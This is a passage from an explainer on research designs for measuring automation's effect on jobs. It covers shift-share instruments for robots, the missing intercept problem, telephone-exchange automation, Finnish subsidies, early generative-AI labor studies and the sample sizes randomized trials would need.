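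The difference between the two countries may come from unions and exports. The German factory losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions, and the gains in services came mostly from robots in the car industry, which sells much of its output abroad. When robots make exported cars cheaper, foreign buyers can buy more of them, which increases the demand for labor in the towns where they are built.

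### What has to be as good as random

A shift-share instrument, also called a Bartik instrument, combines each region's industry shares with industry-wide changes such as robot adoption. At least one of the two must be unrelated to everything else that affects jobs. In *Bartik Instruments*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020) argue that studies of this type usually depend on the shares. This requires that regions with many car workers and regions with few would have followed parallel trends without robots. In effect, the design combines many difference-in-differences comparisons, one for each industry.

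That condition is hard to defend for robots. If fuel prices rise and people buy fewer cars, job losses will be largest in the regions with the most car workers, which also have the highest predicted exposure to robots. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, call industry shares like these "generic", because a region's industry mix measures its exposure to any shock that hits an industry. They name the American robot study as one that cannot plausibly rely on its shares.

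The alternative is to rely on the shifts, here the changes in each industry's use of robots. Suppose a lottery decided which industries got better robots. Regions with many car workers might still differ from others in many ways, but the lottery would be as likely to favor textiles as cars, so across many industries the differences would average out. Without a lottery, the estimates could mislead if the industries that gained robots also had other good or bad luck. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this and found that the industries that gained the most robots were not those facing the most competition from Chinese imports or doing the most offshoring.

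Other differences between industries average out only if there are many industries. With only a few, the ones that gained robots could easily have had something else in common by chance. Borusyak and colleagues recommend calculating an effective number of shifts, 1 / Σ*s*², where *s* is each industry's average share of employment. In North and South together, cars have 30 percent of factory jobs, plastics 25 percent and textiles 45 percent, so the effective number is 1 / (0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.2025) = 2.8. Even a study of 700 regions with this mix of industries would in effect be comparing fewer than three industries. The American study had 19 industries, and one of them, carmaking, used 38 percent of the robots.

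The small number of industries also affects the margins of error. The same events in the car industry affect car towns at opposite ends of a country, so those towns are not independent pieces of evidence. When Dauth and colleagues allowed for this, the standard error on their estimate of factory job losses rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Acemoglu and Restrepo made a similar correction and found no systematic change.

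Regions can also differ in their overall share of factory jobs. If robots go only to factories, a region with more factory workers will have higher predicted exposure even if a lottery distributes the robots, and its employment may be falling because manufacturing is declining everywhere. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing regions with the same share of factory jobs, as the American and German studies do with statistical controls. North and South each have 20 percent of their jobs in factories, so this problem does not affect a comparison of the two.

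### The missing intercept

Suppose all these conditions hold, and each extra robot per 1,000 workers really does lower a region's share of people with jobs by 0.4 points relative to other regions. It would be natural to multiply 0.4 by the average number of new robots and call the result the national loss. But the regional comparison estimates only *b* in the equation

change in employment in region *r* = *a* + *b* × exposure of *r*

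The intercept *a* contains everything that changed employment equally in all regions, including any nationwide effect of robots. Robots make cars cheaper for buyers everywhere, who can then spend more on other things. The robot owners' profits may also go to shareholders in regions with no robots. But laid-off car workers buy fewer goods made elsewhere. The table shows how employment in North and South would change with *b* = −0.4 and different nationwide effects, in percentage points. The last column is the average for a country made up of these two regions, with equal populations.

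| Robots' effect on every region alike | North | South | Gap | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2.7 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| 0 | −2.2 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| +1.0 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| +2.0 | −0.2 | +1.4 | −1.6 | +0.6 |

The regional gap is the same in every row, but the national effect ranges from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.6. Economists call this inability to infer the national effect from the regional gap the missing intercept problem. A larger sample of regions would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not show which row is correct.

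Estimating the national effect from regional data requires assumptions about how regions affect one another. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, regions trade with each other, households across the country share in profits, and robots cut the cost of the tasks they take over by about 30 percent. Applying the regional estimate directly to the 120,000 robots added between 1993 and 2007 gives a loss of 756,000 jobs. The model gives a national loss of about 400,000 jobs, which lowers the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points, and a wage decline of 0.42 percent instead of 0.77 percent.

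That figure depends on the model. In a VoxEU column about an earlier version of the study, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the same regional evidence to estimate a national loss of 0.34 points when they allowed only for trade between regions, and about 0.18 points when they also allowed for the effects on local services.

Studies that compare occupations have the same limitation. If AI led employers to hire fewer people in every occupation, or made the country rich enough that they hired more, the difference between exposed and less exposed young workers in ADP's records could stay at 19 percent.

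### Telephone exchanges that switched at different dates

A simpler design compares cities where one company automated the same job at different times, so it needs no predicted exposure. Operators, most of them young women, connected early telephone calls by hand. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced them with mechanical switches in more than half of the American telephone network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched earlier with cities that switched later or not at all. AT&T decided when each city would switch, so the dates did not reflect the staffing plans of the city's other employers.

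The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent when a city switched to dial service. These jobs had accounted for about 2 percent of young women's employment, so the loss equaled 1 to 1.6 percent of all their jobs. Yet the young women who entered the labor market afterward were just as likely to work as before. Feigenbaum and Gross found that growth in clerical and lower-skilled service jobs, some of them in new kinds of work, made up for the lost operator jobs.

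The women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later, they were more likely than similar operators in other cities to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. A count of young women's jobs in each city would have shown no harm, because by then the displaced operators were older and the count would have covered a new generation. In German factories, the losses fell on newcomers instead, perhaps partly because firing costs there encouraged employers to keep existing staff.

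The study follows people through the census, so it captures jobs at any employer, which AT&T's payroll would not. Its main weakness is that AT&T might have automated first in growing cities, where displaced women could find work more easily. The missing intercept is also still a problem, because cheaper or faster calls could have created jobs in cities that had not yet switched, and a comparison between cities would not count those jobs as an effect of automation.

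Expecting the same recovery from AI would be risky. The switch to dialing affected a single occupation, and offices needed many more clerks at the time. AI can do parts of many occupations at once, including the clerical work that employed the next generation of young women.

### Subsidized machines in Finland

Governments sometimes pay firms to buy new technology, so some firms invest when similar firms do not. *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2022) studies a Finnish program that subsidized manufacturers' purchases of advanced machinery. It uses text analysis to match firms that received subsidies with similar firms that did not.

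Subsidized firms sharply increased their investment in technology, and their employment grew by roughly 20 percent relative to the comparison firms. The mix of skills among their workers did not change. Hirvonen and colleagues attribute these results mainly to firms using the machines to make new products rather than the same products with fewer people. A small metalworking firm that buys a computer-controlled cutter, for example, might win orders for parts it could not make before and need more people to fill them.

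Subsidies provide weaker evidence than a lottery would. Officials choose which applications to fund and may prefer firms with good prospects, although the matching reduces this problem. Firms that apply also usually plan to expand, so we can learn little from the result about firms that automate to cut costs. The subsidy also gives firms money, which could help them hire even if the new technology had no effect on employment.

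The Finnish firms may also have grown at their competitors' expense, as French robot adopters did, and comparing matched firms would not reveal this.

### Applying these designs to AI

Instruments for generative AI are hard to find. Robots spread through different industries over decades, and some countries were well ahead of others. OpenAI released ChatGPT in most rich countries on the same day, and workers could use it for free. No group of countries adopted AI years before the United States, so none can provide the "elsewhere" in the formula. Exposure to AI is also highest in office work, and the occupations and cities with the most office work had their own boom and slump after the pandemic.

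A study of Beijing shows how earlier wage trends can make such estimates hard to interpret. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, used about five million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They predicted each neighborhood's exposure to generative AI from its 2018 industry mix and the national growth of AI-related jobs. In neighborhoods with exposure one standard deviation higher, wage growth was 0.436 log points lower, which corresponds to wages about 35 percent lower. But wages in the more exposed neighborhoods were already following a different trend before ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers advise interpreting the estimate cautiously.

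The industry shares are a likely reason. Chinese regulators tightened their rules for technology companies from 2021, and a property slump began in 2022, so a neighborhood's 2018 industry mix also measured its exposure to those events. The shifts are questionable too, because Beijing is one of China's main centers of AI, so national growth in AI jobs partly measures growth in Beijing.

He and colleagues also made a simpler comparison of neighborhoods before and after ChatGPT's release, and this one did pass its test for earlier trends. It gives a wage decline of about 13 percent, a little over a third of the shift-share figure. Both estimates use wages in job advertisements, so neither measures how many people had jobs.

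*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used 2024 interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. About 12 percent used generative AI for their jobs, and the share ranged from under 3 percent to about a quarter across countries. Using a shift-share design, the paper found no clear effect of AI adoption on whether workers said technology had removed or added tasks. Adoption was still low in most countries, so this is weak evidence about later years. The survey interviewed only people in work, so it excluded those who had lost their jobs and were still out of work.

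### Freelance work after ChatGPT

Employers did not choose the release of ChatGPT, and researchers can use online freelance marketplaces to study its effects quickly. A client who wants a product description or a translation can try a chatbot the same week, without laying anyone off. The marketplaces also record work that is missing from payroll data.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, compared freelancers on the marketplace Upwork whose work ChatGPT could do, such as writing, with freelancers in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's launch, the affected freelancers' monthly contracts fell by about 2 percent and their monthly earnings by about 5 percent relative to the others. Earnings per contract fell by about 3 percent, so clients were either paying less for the same work or buying smaller jobs. A strong record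 did not protect freelancers, and some evidence suggests that the most successful lost more than average.

Later studies found larger effects on demand. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that clients' job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of the launch. Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, found that demand for the skills that chatbots could most easily replace, such as translation, fell 20 to 50 percent below its expected level, while demand for people who could build chatbots rose. Henseke cites both studies as early evidence of falling demand for AI-exposed work.

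A 2 percent drop in contracts is compatible with a 21 percent drop in posts because the first measures work per freelancer and the second measures total posts by clients. If 100 writers share 100 posts a month, and posts fall to 79 while 20 writers leave the marketplace, the remaining 80 have almost as much work each as before.

Neither figure measures lost jobs, because a writer who loses clients on Upwork may find others elsewhere, and a client that stops buying articles may have an employee write them with a chatbot. Like the payroll comparisons, the studies assume that exposed and less exposed work would have followed parallel paths without ChatGPT, and demand for online freelancers was already falling from its pandemic peak. Any writers who moved into the less affected categories would have increased competition there, shrinking the measured gap in earnings.

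These studies cover 2022 and 2023, when chatbots made more mistakes and could not complete long projects. They are useful evidence that AI replaced some contract work almost immediately, but their estimates are poor guides to the size of the effect in 2026, when AI agents can do far more of a freelancer's job.

### What randomized trials measure

Many researchers have assigned AI tools at random, which avoids the bias that arises when firms and workers choose whether to use them. In an early trial, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave college-educated professionals short writing tasks. Those who could use ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher in quality. The participants were working for the researchers, so the trial could not show how many writers an employer would keep.

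Trials inside companies come closer to that decision but still don't measure it. Henseke describes a trial in which some office workers got access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Those workers spent less time on email, but the number and mix of their tasks did not change.

This kind of trial might show no effect on jobs even if the tool replaced workers. Suppose a company with 100 employees gives AI to 50 of them at random, and the AI saves each of those 50 a tenth of their time. The company now needs five fewer people. If it leaves the next five vacancies empty, whichever group they arise in, its headcount falls to 95. The people with AI are no more likely to leave than the people without it, so a comparison of the two groups would correctly measure the gain in output per worker but show no effect on employment.

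To measure employment, a trial would have to assign AI to whole firms, because firms decide how many people to hire. It would also have to be large, because headcounts vary for many other reasons. A common rule for the number of firms needed in each group is

firms per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation of growth / effect to detect)²

Suppose the growth of small firms' headcounts has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Detecting a 3 percent fall in employment then takes 16 × (30/3)² = 1,600 firms in each group, if every firm offered AI uses it and no other firm does. In the subscription lottery, some losers bought AI anyway and many winners never used it, so the difference in headcount growth between the groups was only 1.2 points. Detecting that difference takes 16 × (30/1.2)² = 10,000 firms in each group, ten times as many as the lottery had.

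Such a trial would have to run for several years, because companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave do so slowly. It would also have to count agency workers and contractors.

To measure job losses at competitors of firms that adopt AI, researchers need to randomize both towns and firms. They could pick half of 200 towns by lottery and, in those towns only, offer AI to a random half of the bookkeeping firms. Comparing the firms without an offer in the chosen towns with firms in the other towns would show whether the adopters had taken their customers. This design would still miss customers won from firms in distant towns, and any change in prices or spending that affected all 200 towns equally.
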